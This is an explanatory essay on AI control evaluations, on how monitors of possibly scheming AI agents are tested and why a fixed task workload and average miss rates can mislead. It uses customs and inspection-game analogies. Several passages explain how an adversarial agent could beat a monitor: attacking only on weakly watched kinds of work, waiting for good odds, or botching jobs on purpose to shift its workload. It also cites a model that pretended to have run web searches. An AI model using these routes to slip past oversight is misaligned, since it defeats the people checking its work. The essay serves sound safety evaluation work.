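# What AI control evaluations with a fixed workload can show about a scheming agent

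## What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would stop an AI agent that was deliberately trying to cause harm. An AI agent here is a language model with tools. It reads a request, runs commands or operates a computer, looks at the results and carries on until it finishes the job. AI companies increasingly use such agents for internal work, including model training and safety research. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) note in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all reported control evaluations in recent system cards, the documents companies publish alongside new models.

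Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer did not intend. A scheming agent might do its assigned work well for months and act on its other goals only where it expected to get away with it. A control evaluation can be worth running even if nobody believes today's agents scheme, though there is some reason to want one soon. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concludes that agents inside AI companies at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. The agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust, but METR expected their plausible robustness to grow substantially within months.

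The safeguard under test is usually a monitor, a system (most often another AI model) that reads an agent's work and flags what looks suspicious. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a monitor that reads a transcript of the agent's actions after the fact. In this setup, human reviewers then judge whether whatever the monitor flagged is a real concern and decide how to respond. Other monitors score each step before the agent carries it out.

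If the monitor is itself an AI model, it could be scheming too. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer believes is not scheming watches a stronger model that might be. The developer believes this largely because the monitor is weak, and *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that such trust will be harder to establish as models become more competent. Under a broader definition, a model is trusted if its behaviour in the evaluation represents its behaviour in deployment in every way that matters for safety. The evaluator can therefore leave a trusted model in place and watch it work, but needs somebody to play the part of an untrusted model.

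The chance that an agent schemes and causes serious harm is the chance that it is scheming multiplied by the chance that harm follows if it is. Alignment work tries to reduce the first factor. A control evaluation addresses the second, which is why somebody has to play the part of the scheming agent. Redwood Research introduced the approach, and its paper *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it could not do damage even if it were egregiously misaligned. Evaluators can check this by measuring what a model is able to get past the safeguards, whatever it is inclined to do.

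Evaluators do not have a known schemer to test, so they use a red team, the people or models that play the attacker. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes this as replacing the abstract question of whether an AI would be safe if it were scheming with "can our red team construct a model that bypasses our safety measures?" Evaluators can answer the second question by counting the red team's successes, but they need a further argument to get from that count to an answer to the first.

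### A worked example

Evaluators build these tests from pairs of tasks. The main task is ordinary work that a user might request, and the side task is a harmful objective that the attacker pursues at the same time while trying not to draw the monitor's attention. In one pair from *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues), the main task is to work out from a user's emails how much she owes each of her friends and pay them, and the side task is to send $5,000 to an outsider as well. The main tasks together form the benign workload, which is fixed when the evaluator sets the tasks and their proportions in advance and the agent cannot change them.

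Suppose a company wants to use an agent for routine work on its internal software, with a monitor reading every transcript. The evaluator first gives the agent 1,000 ordinary tasks with no side task. The monitor assigns each transcript a suspicion score, and the evaluator sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of these honest runs. Next, a red team makes 200 attempts at harmful side tasks during the same kind of work. The monitor flags 190 of them. Of the 10 it misses, 5 succeed and 5 fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

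| Quantity | Count | Out of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 50 flagged | 1,000 honest runs | 5% |
| Catch rate | 190 flagged | 200 attack attempts | 95% |
| Miss rate | 10 unflagged | 200 attack attempts | 5% |
| Undetected success rate | 5 unflagged that reached their goal | 200 attack attempts | 2.5% |

The evaluator chose one of the 5% figures, a share of honest work, and measured the other, a share of attacks. The two are linked only through the threshold. If the evaluator lowers it, the monitor will catch at least as many attacks and raise at least as many false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026), which tests agents that work through a computer's graphical interface, reports the two rates together. One monitor caught 97% of completed attacks while flagging 3% of honest runs. The right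 threshold depends on how many transcripts the reviewers can read. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a company with 20,000 honest runs a week would send its reviewers 1,000 innocent transcripts.

The 2.5% is a share of attack attempts. It is not the probability that the deployed agent will cause harm, or the share of the agent's work that is harmful. Calculating either would require knowing how often the agent attacks, and the example contains no information about that.

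The undetected success rate also combines the monitor's ability to detect attacks with the attacker's ability to complete them. Five of the ten attempts that the monitor missed failed anyway. A more skilled red team might have completed all ten, which would have doubled the undetected success rate to 5% even though the monitor made the same mistakes. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov avoid this by counting only completed attacks when they score a monitor, reasoning that incomplete attempts would confuse the quality of the monitoring with the agent's own failures and refusals. That is a sensible choice for comparing monitors, but it can change the denominator a lot. The invented example does not include how many of the 190 flagged attempts also reached their goal. If all of them did, the monitor missed 5 of 195 completed attacks, or about 2.6%. If 95 did, it missed 5 of 100. If none did, it missed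 all 5.

Published definitions of success vary in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues count a success only if the attacker finishes both the main task and the side task. The nearest real counterpart to the invented example is METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a prototype with 6 main tasks and 9 side tasks. It reports the undetected success rate as "percent uncaught", the share of an agent's side-task runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor does not flag it. METR also set its threshold at 5% false alarms, but it had far fewer honest runs, only 120, so the threshold depended on about six of them. When METR accounted for the resulting uncertainty in the threshold, some of its 95% confidence intervals grew to around 50 percentage points wide. The threshold in the invented example is steadier because it is based on 50 flagged runs, at least for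 work that resembles the example's 1,000 tasks.

The example also assumes that an attack is caught once the monitor flags it, but in a company a flag only starts the review. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reader. Reviewers can also approve a real attack by mistake or get to it too late. An evaluator can test whether the company would have stopped the 190 attacks that the monitor flagged, but this one did not.

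### Clean runs and attack runs

The 1,000 runs and the 200 attempts are different kinds of evidence, though people often conflate them. In a clean run, the agent does ordinary work and nobody sees anything bad. In an attack run, a stand-in attacker works inside the same tasks. Control OSWorld follows the usual design. The agent's prompt contains only the main task in honest mode and adds the side task in attack mode. The monitor never sees which prompt the agent received.

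Only the clean runs show the agent's own conduct. They are used to set the threshold, and a company may also want to cite them as a record of good behaviour, such as a thousand tasks completed without harm. The attack runs test the safeguards. They don't show what the agent would do if left alone, because the red team told or trained the attacker to attack. Clean runs can't replace them as a test of the safeguards, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have a perfect false-alarm rate and still be useless.

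Suppose the company then writes that its agent "completed 1,000 tasks without incident under a monitor that catches 95% of attacks". Both claims can be true, but the 1,000 tasks were done by an agent to which nobody gave a harmful objective, and the 95% describes attacks by a red team carrying out its instructions. No run in the evaluation shows this agent attacking by its own choice. The two claims together therefore don't support the conclusion readers will naturally draw, that the agent is probably honest and that the monitor would very likely catch it if it were not. The clean runs do not lower the 2.5%, and a low undetected success rate is not evidence that the agent is honest.

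An "honest" run is one in which the evaluator gave the agent no side task. The evaluator infers from this that there was nothing to find, and so counts the 50 flags as false alarms. That inference is very likely right for most agents and most tasks, but it is odd to leave it unchecked in a test designed around the possibility that the agent is scheming.

### What the evaluator has fixed

Both kinds of run depend on choices the evaluator makes beforehand, most obviously the choice of tasks. UK AISI says that strong models should be reasonably competent at the main tasks and weaker models much worse. It also says that the side tasks should not need any tool or permission that the main tasks don't, since the defenders could then flag every use of it. These are good criteria for designing an experiment, but they don't address how often each kind of task comes up in real use, which engineers call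 the operational profile. The main tasks in Control OSWorld come from an existing benchmark of computer skills.

A fixed workload also sets the proportions of its tasks. The undetected success rate is an average over attempts, so an evaluator who runs twice as many attempts on easy targets will report a higher rate even if the agent, the attacker and the monitor stay the same. The effect can be large. The strongest attackers that Kutasov and colleagues tested succeeded in more than half of attempts on the easiest task pairs and almost none on the hardest.

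The evaluator has also fixed a sample of honest behaviour, because the threshold comes from it. The threshold depends on both the monitor and the particular agent whose honest work it scores. When Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov gave two monitors honest runs from the same agent, one needed a threshold of 26 out of 100 to flag 5% of them and the other needed 69. A threshold that suits the 1,000 runs in the example could also be too strict or too lax for an agent that does honest work differently, or for the same agent after an update.

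The last choice is the attacker. An attack policy is the rule or model that decides what the stand-in attacker does on each task, and its quality depends on the red team's skill and patience. Griffin and colleagues found that changing only the attacker, on a fixed set of tasks, moved the share of completed attacks that one monitor missed from 0.2% to as much as 23.0%. This is the most troubling of the four choices, because a reader who saw only the lower figure could not tell that the higher one was possible. The red team's attacker may also fall short of what the agent could do at its best, a shortfall that evaluators call the elicitation gap. In the example, the attacker attacks on all 200 occasions because the evaluator asked for 200 attempts, and it never decides that the odds on a task are poor and does the honest work instead.

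In the example, 5 of the red team's 200 attempts succeeded without a flag. That result is sound for this red team, this mixture of tasks and the threshold set from these honest runs. These conditions begin to define the result's claim scope, meaning the systems, tasks, adversaries and dates to which it applies. The company, however, wanted to know about an agent that would face tasks nobody had sampled, have aims no red team had given it and decide for itself when to act on them. What conclusions about that agent do 1,000 clean runs and a 2.5% undetected success rate support?

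## The workload as an assumption

The 2.5% in the example came from one mixture of tasks, and the company's agent will be given a different one. Software engineers had the same difficulty with ordinary program failures. A faulty program usually fails only when it receives an input that triggers the fault. Two offices can therefore see very different failure rates from identical copies of a program if their staff use it for different things.

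Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a way to write this dependence down. An operational profile is a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used", in the form of a list of the operations a system performs and the probability of each. Musa (1999) gives the start of one for a product that forwards phone calls. An answered voice call with no pager has a probability of 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, and a fax call has 0.15. The probabilities in the full list add up to 1. If testers draw their test cases in these proportions, the failure rate they measure estimates the rate these customers will experience. The estimate holds for other customers only if they use the product in much the same way, or if all of its operations fail equally often.

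### Reweighting a result

The overall rate is a weighted average:

R = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of cases that are of kind i, rᵢ is the rate measured on that kind, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of attacks hidden in routine code changes and 20% of attacks hidden in work on the company's servers. If 90% of attacks come during code changes and 10% during server work, the overall miss rate is

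(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 3.8%

If the attacks divide equally, it is

(0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 11%

Both calculations use the same miss rate for each kind of work. Moving ten percentage points of the workload from code changes to server work raises the overall miss rate by 1.8 points, a tenth of the gap between the two miss rates. If the monitor missed 4% of attacks on every kind of work, its overall miss rate would be 4% under any mix. So an evaluator only needs to match the proportions of the kinds of work on which the monitor does noticeably better or worse.

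An overall miss rate weights each kind of task by its share of attacks. Those shares match the shares of ordinary work only if an attack is equally likely on every task, and an adversary who chose where to act would break that assumption.

A false-alarm rate is weighted by each kind of task's share of honest work, so it depends on the ordinary workload. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 honest runs in the example were code changes, of which the monitor flagged 27, or 3%, and 100 were server work, of which it flagged 23, or 23%. Together these give the 50 flags and the 5% rate. A team that split its time equally between the two would see 13% of its honest runs flagged. With 20,000 honest runs a week, reviewers would receive 2,600 innocent transcripts instead of 1,000. The company could raise the threshold until the rate returned to 5%, but the monitor would then tend to catch fewer attacks, so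 a change in honest work alone can weaken the safeguard.

Reweighting requires a decent estimate for each kind of task, but a sample that follows the operational profile includes few cases of the rare kinds. In a 90/10 mix, only 20 of the red team's 200 attempts would fall on server work. If the monitor missed 4 of those, the measured miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. Even if the 2% miss rate for code changes were known exactly, the rate for the 50/50 mix could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. An evaluator who expects the mix to change should therefore test the rare kinds more often than they occur in use, and apply the weights afterwards.

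The formula also lacks a miss rate for any kind of work that deployment includes but the evaluation left out. Suppose 5% of attacks come during such work and the miss rate on the other attacks is 3.8%. The overall miss rate could be as low as 3.6% if the monitor catches every attack during the omitted work, or as high as 8.6% if it catches none of them.

### From failures to breaches

Musa's callers are not trying to make the phone system fail. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether measures of this kind also work for systems that somebody is trying to break. They wanted to treat a security breach like a failure, so that a system's owner could know how often to expect one, as well as which safeguards the developers had installed. They argued that, strictly speaking, a system has a reliability only in a stated environment.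 A measure of security would also need a stated environment.

They found that time was the hardest part of the analogy to keep. A program in constant use is always exposed to its own faults, but an insecure system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which could include money, hours and skill. Reliability engineers already do something similar for the protection system of a nuclear reactor. These engineers may state the system's chance of failing each time the reactor needs it, because the frequency of emergencies should not affect anybody's judgement of the system. An undetected success rate follows the same convention because it is a share of attempts.

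Effort does not capture everything about an environment, though. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that a system's legitimate use may make it easier to breach with the same effort from an attacker. This seems plausible for an AI agent, since an odd command is harder to notice among other odd commands than among tidy code changes.

The analogy is weakest for the attacks themselves. Attackers learn, abandon methods that have stopped working and invent new ones, so Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers rely on. But to a system's owner, an attack that nobody had imagined looks a lot like an innocent input that nobody had anticipated, and they left it to experiment to find out how much the difference mattered. In a control evaluation, an operational profile is a reasonable description of the ordinary tasks, which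 come from employees who are not trying to defeat anything, but a much poorer description of what an attacker does.

### When one task leads to another

A list of probabilities treats each request as a separate draw, but real requests often follow from earlier ones. In *Open Versus Closed* (2006), Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter studied how this dependence affects tests of web servers and databases. In an open workload, requests arrive regardless of what happened to earlier ones. In a closed workload, a fixed number of users each send a request, wait for the reply, think for a while and send another, so requests arrive more slowly when the server is slow. They argued that many real systems are partly open, meaning that users arrive on their own schedule and, after each reply, make another request with probability p. The average visit is then 1/(1 − p) requests long, or five requests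 if p is 0.8.

Schroeder and colleagues found that the average response time in an open system could be ten or more times as long as in a closed one, even when they kept the server equally busy and the requests equally demanding. Most of the traffic generators they surveyed produced closed workloads. It was hard to tell which kind many of them produced, apparently because their builders had not thought this worth documenting.

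The effect was on response times, so its size can't be used to predict the effect on a monitor. The distinction still matters for AI agents, in a broader form, because how well an agent does one task can determine which task it gets next. A fixed workload is open because the evaluator hands over task 37 whether the agent did task 36 well or badly. In a company, a bad code change leads to a debugging job. Suppose that the monitor misses 2% of attacks during routine jobs and 20% during debugging, each botched routine job leads to one debugging job, debugging always succeeds, and attacks are equally likely on any task.

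| Routine jobs the agent botches | Routine/debugging mix | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 90/10 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 3 | 75/25 | 6.5% |
| Every one | 50/50 | 11% |

The employees make the same original requests in all three rows. A company that replaced its agent with a clumsier one could nearly double its miss rate without changing the monitor or those requests, and an evaluation with a fixed workload would not detect the increase. This can happen without bad intent, but an agent could also change its workload in the same way by botching jobs deliberately.

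### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two large tests of intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. These systems read network traffic or computer logs and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack. Like monitors for AI agents, they have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate depends on what normal activity looks like.

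*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends*, by Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, describes three ways the laboratory could obtain normal activity. The first was to record the traffic of a working Air Force base and occasionally attack a few of its machines. No commander would agree to that, the recordings would contain private e-mail and passwords, and nobody could be certain that the traffic labelled normal was free of real attacks. The second was to remove the private material from a recording and insert attacks afterwards, but the removal was hard to do reliably and the insertion might leave traces. The laboratory chose the third, which was to synthesise everything.

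The team first recorded how much traffic a local base produced and which services it used. They then built an isolated network on which a few computers imitated thousands, and wrote scripts to do the work of the staff. A scripted manager read and answered e-mail, a secretary wrote and formatted memos, and a programmer wrote, compiled and tested programs. Some real people also sent requests to a live system administrator, who repaired the damage from attacks as well. The attackers included a spy who left a back door, a novice who broke in and left, and a malicious employee. In 1998 this produced seven weeks of labelled data for the developers to tune their systems on, and two weeks of unlabelled data for the test. The nine weeks contained more than 300 attacks of 38 types.

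For the second round, described in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues added Windows machines and many new attacks, and scored systems from eight research groups. They reported each system's detection rate at no more than ten false alarms a day. The best system for each category of attack detected, on average, 72% of old attacks carried out without stealth and 19% of new ones. The overall rate is again an average weighted by the mix of attacks, so the same systems on the same network would have scored 67% on a test with nine old attacks for every new one, and about 46% on a test with equal numbers.

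John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a critique mostly of the 1998 round. His most important objection was that nobody had shown that the synthetic traffic set off false alarms as real traffic would. The laboratory had matched properties such as the frequencies of words in e-mails and the use of various programs, which may have little to do with whether a detector raises false alarms. Real networks also carry a lot of harmless junk traffic. For example, badly written software sends sudden floods of packets that look just like an attempt to overwhelm a machine, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included such floods.

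The simulated base also had very little network traffic. McHugh calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second for four days of the training data. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged around 500, and the university's engineering school about 10,000. McHugh expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic if the mix of traffic stayed the same. The 1999 data averaged about 40 kilobits per second, so on that assumption a detector with ten false alarms a day would produce about 125 in the Portland building and 2,500 in the engineering school. Lippmann and colleagues considered anything above hundreds a day impractical. They also acknowledged that the low false-alarm rates were probably due to light and steady traffic, and to the three weeks of training data that developers could use to tune their systems.

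The mix of attacks was also artificial. In 1998 the laboratory used between 34 and 114 attacks of each of its four main kinds, although probes, in which an attacker scans for weaknesses, were by far the most common in real life. It also aimed most of the test attacks at a handful of machines, 45 of them at a single computer. A developer who noticed this in the training data could have ignored the other machines on the base and cut false alarms without any penalty. McHugh did not accuse anybody of doing so.

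In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found accidental differences between the attacks and the background traffic. For example, the field that limits how far a packet can travel took certain values only in attack traffic. A detector could use such differences to catch attacks without recognising anything harmful about them. When they mixed real traffic into the data, the detectors they tried found fewer attacks.

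The absolute scores therefore described how well these systems did on Lincoln's simulated base, and a buyer could not treat them as forecasts for a real one. Comparisons between systems were more reliable, but they still carried some risk. McHugh quotes an early researcher on spotting words in speech automatically, who found that comparisons of techniques changed with the test collection and became stable only when the collection was much larger. The finding that detectors missed most new attacks probably still holds, because it compares results within one workload and the known flaws tended to make detection easier. McHugh acknowledges that the task was difficult and calls the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective one. An artificial workload may turn out to be harmless, but McHugh thinks the people who built it have to show that it is.

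### Where AI evaluations get their tasks

AI evaluators have much the same choices as Lincoln did. Many build their own environments, such as SHADE-Arena. Attacks in such an environment can run to the end without hurting anybody, and the evaluator can check automatically whether they worked. However, the mix of tasks reflects what the designers thought of and managed to build. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, October 2026) used results from one purpose-built setting to predict the safety figures of another, with a root mean squared error of about 10 percentage points.

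Public benchmarks, the source of the main tasks in Control OSWorld, save the evaluator this work and let outsiders repeat the test. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks with answers that are easy to mark, so the mix of tasks differs from that of ordinary work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. A model under test might behave differently after noticing such signs, and even if it didn't notice them, its tasks would still be unlike ordinary work.

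An evaluator can take the workload's proportions from records of real use. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Such a record reflects the mix of users and requests when it was made, and both change over time. It also contains the old model's answers, so an evaluator can learn what people asked for but still needs a way to find out what a new model would have done in reply.

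### Simulated deployment

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to supply the missing replies. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after that message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content that OpenAI's rules forbid and lies to users about tool use. The share of replies with a given fault was the forecast of that fault's rate after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates. They did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their main predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the procedure after the model came out.

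Their comparison with an older method is a good test of how much the proportions matter. OpenAI had a set of "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that had previously made models misbehave. For faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time. Simulated deployment was right 92% of the time on the comparable categories, and 84% across all categories that changed that much. Both methods used real user messages, but the Challenging Prompts were a selection of the worst cases, while the simulation used a random sample.

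Simulation was less impressive at predicting the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the correlation would be the same if every forecast had been five times too high. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, simulation did about as well overall as assuming that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It did better on 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the categories that had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it did better on 8 of 11, and those are presumably the ones a company most needs to know about before a release.

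The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the source of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 write replies to conversations from its own deployment. Those conversations had the real mix of requests, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. They also compared those replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the previous release, which isolated the effect of the change in conversations. Most of the large errors came from the imperfect simulation. Without that source of error, the largest forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

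For this product, an out-of-date mix of conversations did less damage to the estimates than a poor imitation of the tools. That is encouraging, but successive versions of one chatbot are about the most favourable case possible. The sample excluded business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through its developer interface, and conversations with attached files. The simulation also covered only a single reply, so it could not show how a user's next request would depend on that reply, although simulating further replies did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early trials. When the researchers replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat's older ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They still picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, so the old public workload kept some value for outside evaluators, who may have nothing better.

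Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools act on files and services that keep changing. Running an unreleased agent on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model write the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. Without any of this help, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the sessions looked real. But Lincoln's traffic also resembled a real base's by the measures the laboratory had chosen, so a control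 evaluator would still need to check that a monitor raises false alarms on simulated sessions as often as on real ones.

The forecasts concern how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. No red team took part, so their accuracy supports the choice of workload but not any estimate of how many attacks a monitor would miss. They are also of little use for very rare events, since a fault that appears once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky kinds of conversation more heavily, then weighting the rate measured for each kind by how common it is in real use. This requires a rate and a weight for every kind of task, and the evaluator has neither for requests that a new tool makes possible for the first time.

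## Why an average does not bound an adversary who chooses

Even a perfect forecast of the agent's workload would give the company only an average over tasks. An average describes a hazard well if where it strikes doesn't depend on the defences. If one house in ten has no lightning rod and lightning strikes houses at random, about one strike in ten will hit an unprotected house. But a burglar can look for the house without an alarm before choosing which one to rob. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) draws the same contrast between a tornado and an attacker who studies how the defender has spread its resources before deciding where to strike.

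The argument against relying on the average depends on three premises: protection varies between situations, the adversary has some choice among them, and it has some information about where protection is weak. If all three hold, the adversary's success rate can exceed the average, up to the rate in the least protected situation it can reach.

### Three ports

Suppose a country has three ports, and customs officers at each miss a different share of the contraband that passes through.

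| Port | Share of traffic | Contraband missed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 1% | 0.80 points |
| Medium | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Small | 5% | 40% | 2.00 points |
| All ports | 100% | | 3.55% |

A smuggler who spreads his containers in proportion to the traffic gets 3.55% of them through. One who knows about the small port sends everything there and gets 40% through, about eleven times as much. One who finds the small port half the time, and otherwise ships in proportion to the traffic, gets

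(0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 3.55%) ≈ 21.8%

The officers do their work equally well in all three cases. A smuggler also needs very little knowledge to break a limit set close to the average. If customs had promised that no more than 5% of contraband would get through, the smuggler could break that limit by finding the small port only about 4% of the time.

The smuggler's success rate is the same kind of weighted average as before, but he sets the weights. If aᵢ is the share of his containers that he sends to port i, wᵢ is that port's share of traffic and rᵢ is its miss rate, he beats the average by

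Σ (aᵢ − wᵢ) × rᵢ

This is zero if every port has the same miss rate, or if the smuggler spreads his containers across the ports in proportion to their traffic. It is positive if he favours ports with high miss rates. It can also be negative, since a smuggler who wrongly believed that the large port was careless would send his containers there and get only 1% through.

### Whether the premises hold for an AI agent

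An AI monitor almost certainly gives more protection on some tasks than on others. The wide spread of success rates across SHADE-Arena's task pairs supports this, although part of the spread probably reflects how hard the side tasks were to carry out. An overall rate can hide this variation. Suppose that 20 of the red team's 200 attempts in the company's evaluation took place during server work, and that all 5 undetected successes were among them. The undetected success rate would then be 25% for server work, zero for everything else, and 2.5% overall.

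An evaluator could report the miss rate for the worst kind of task instead of the average, but that figure can be too low or too high. It can be too low because it is itself an average, as the small port's 40% is. If the port's officers miss 5% by day and 75% by night, and the traffic divides equally, a smuggler who knows their shifts can move everything at night and get 75% through. The figure can be too high when the samples are small, because the worst measured rate is partly due to chance. If a monitor misses 5% of attacks on each of ten kinds of task, and the red team makes 20 attempts on each, there is a better than even chance that at least one kind will have a measured miss rate of 15% or more.

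Employees normally decide which tasks an agent gets, but the agent can still choose which of them to attack. Suppose a freight company assigned the smuggler's containers to ports at random, and he learned each container's destination before he packed it. He could put contraband in the ones bound for the small port and legal goods in the rest. With 50 containers, there is a 92% chance that at least one would go to the small port. Random assignment would slow him down, but it would not bring his success rate back to 3.55%. In a control evaluation that Ge-Wang and colleagues reported in 2026, measured safety fell when the red team could choose where to attack.

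Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success is at least p. The higher p is, the longer he waits and the more often he succeeds when he acts. The probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" therefore has no definite value until somebody specifies p. An undetected success rate is this kind of probability, and the red team in the company's evaluation attacked on all 200 occasions without waiting for a better chance.

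An adversary's aims can limit its choices. A smuggler with a deadline may have to use whichever port comes up, and one whose only buyer lives beside the large port will get 1% through. Similarly, an agent that wants to steal something stored on a particular server may be able to try in only a few tasks. For such an aim, the average over all tasks could be too high as well as too low.

The remaining premise concerns information. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a case in which a small amount of information may have had a large effect. A passenger on Munich's public transport can pay the fare f or travel without a ticket and risk the fine b. If inspectors check a share p of passengers, dodging the fare costs p × b on average, so dodging stops saving money when p reaches f/b. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the inspectors should check one passenger in 20. Munich's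 real figures were close to this rule. In theory, passengers would then dodge just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of that cost.

Avenhaus speculates that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. He also suspects that the inspectors took too little account of when and how often different passengers travelled. The overall rate of checks may have been about right, but dodgers who could see an inspector coming would have been checked less often than that rate suggests.

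### Moving the inspectors

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test extended into a game, because an inspected party with something to hide can tamper with the data that the inspector tests. The inspector has limited resources and must allocate them with that party's reaction in mind. In the simplest case, this means spreading inspections so that a violator gains nothing by preferring one place to another.

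Suppose the three ports handle 10,000 containers a day and an inspection always finds contraband. The officers currently inspect 9,645 of those containers. Spreading the same number of inspections evenly gives a very different result.

| Port | Containers a day | Inspected now | Missed now | Inspected if spread evenly | Missed if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,000 | 7,920 | 1% | 7,716 | 3.55% |
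| Medium | 1,500 | 1,425 | 5% | 1,447 | 3.55% |
| Small | 500 | 300 | 40% | 482 | 3.55% |

Customs has moved 204 inspections a day, about 2% of the total, and the best a smuggler can do has fallen from 40% to 3.55%. The average has not changed, so a customs service that looked only at the average would see no reason to move them, and would see a reason not to if inspections cost slightly more at the small port.

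The even split works this well because the example assumes that the small port is weak for lack of inspections. If its officers already inspected every container but used a scanner that missed 40% of contraband, extra inspections would achieve nothing, and customs would have to buy a better scanner. An AI developer can be in either position. It can give human reviewers more transcripts from a neglected kind of work, but this will not help if neither the monitor nor the reviewers understand the work well enough to recognise an attack.

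An even split is also right only if success is worth the same everywhere. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, and that violations will still tend to concentrate there. If contraband landed at the small port sold for half as much, and the only penalty were losing the goods, the smuggler would be indifferent between the ports when customs missed 3.4% at the larger ones and 6.8% at the small one. He could also vary how much he ships, as *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband* (Hohzaki, 2011) models. A miss rate that counts all attempts equally will understate the harm if the biggest attempts go where protection is weakest.

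Sometimes the adversary can choose not to act. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if inspectors detect it. It complies if the chance of escaping detection is below b/(b + d). By the same rule, a smuggler who faces a 40% miss rate at a port will ship contraband if success is worth more than 1.5 times what he loses when caught. If the miss rate is 3.55% at every port, success has to be worth more than 27 times that loss. Moving 204 inspections could therefore stop some smugglers from shipping at all, but only those who fear the penalty. It is much harder to say what a scheming agent would lose by being caught, or how much that would matter to it.

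A leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, is the usual model of a defender whose enemy watches first. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it before picking a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) describes two systems built on this model. One scheduled police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigned armed air marshals to flights. The attacker may learn the probability that a terminal has a patrol, but not whether it will have one on a given morning. Similarly, customs could publish the even split without helping the smuggler, as long as he could not tell which containers the officers would pick.

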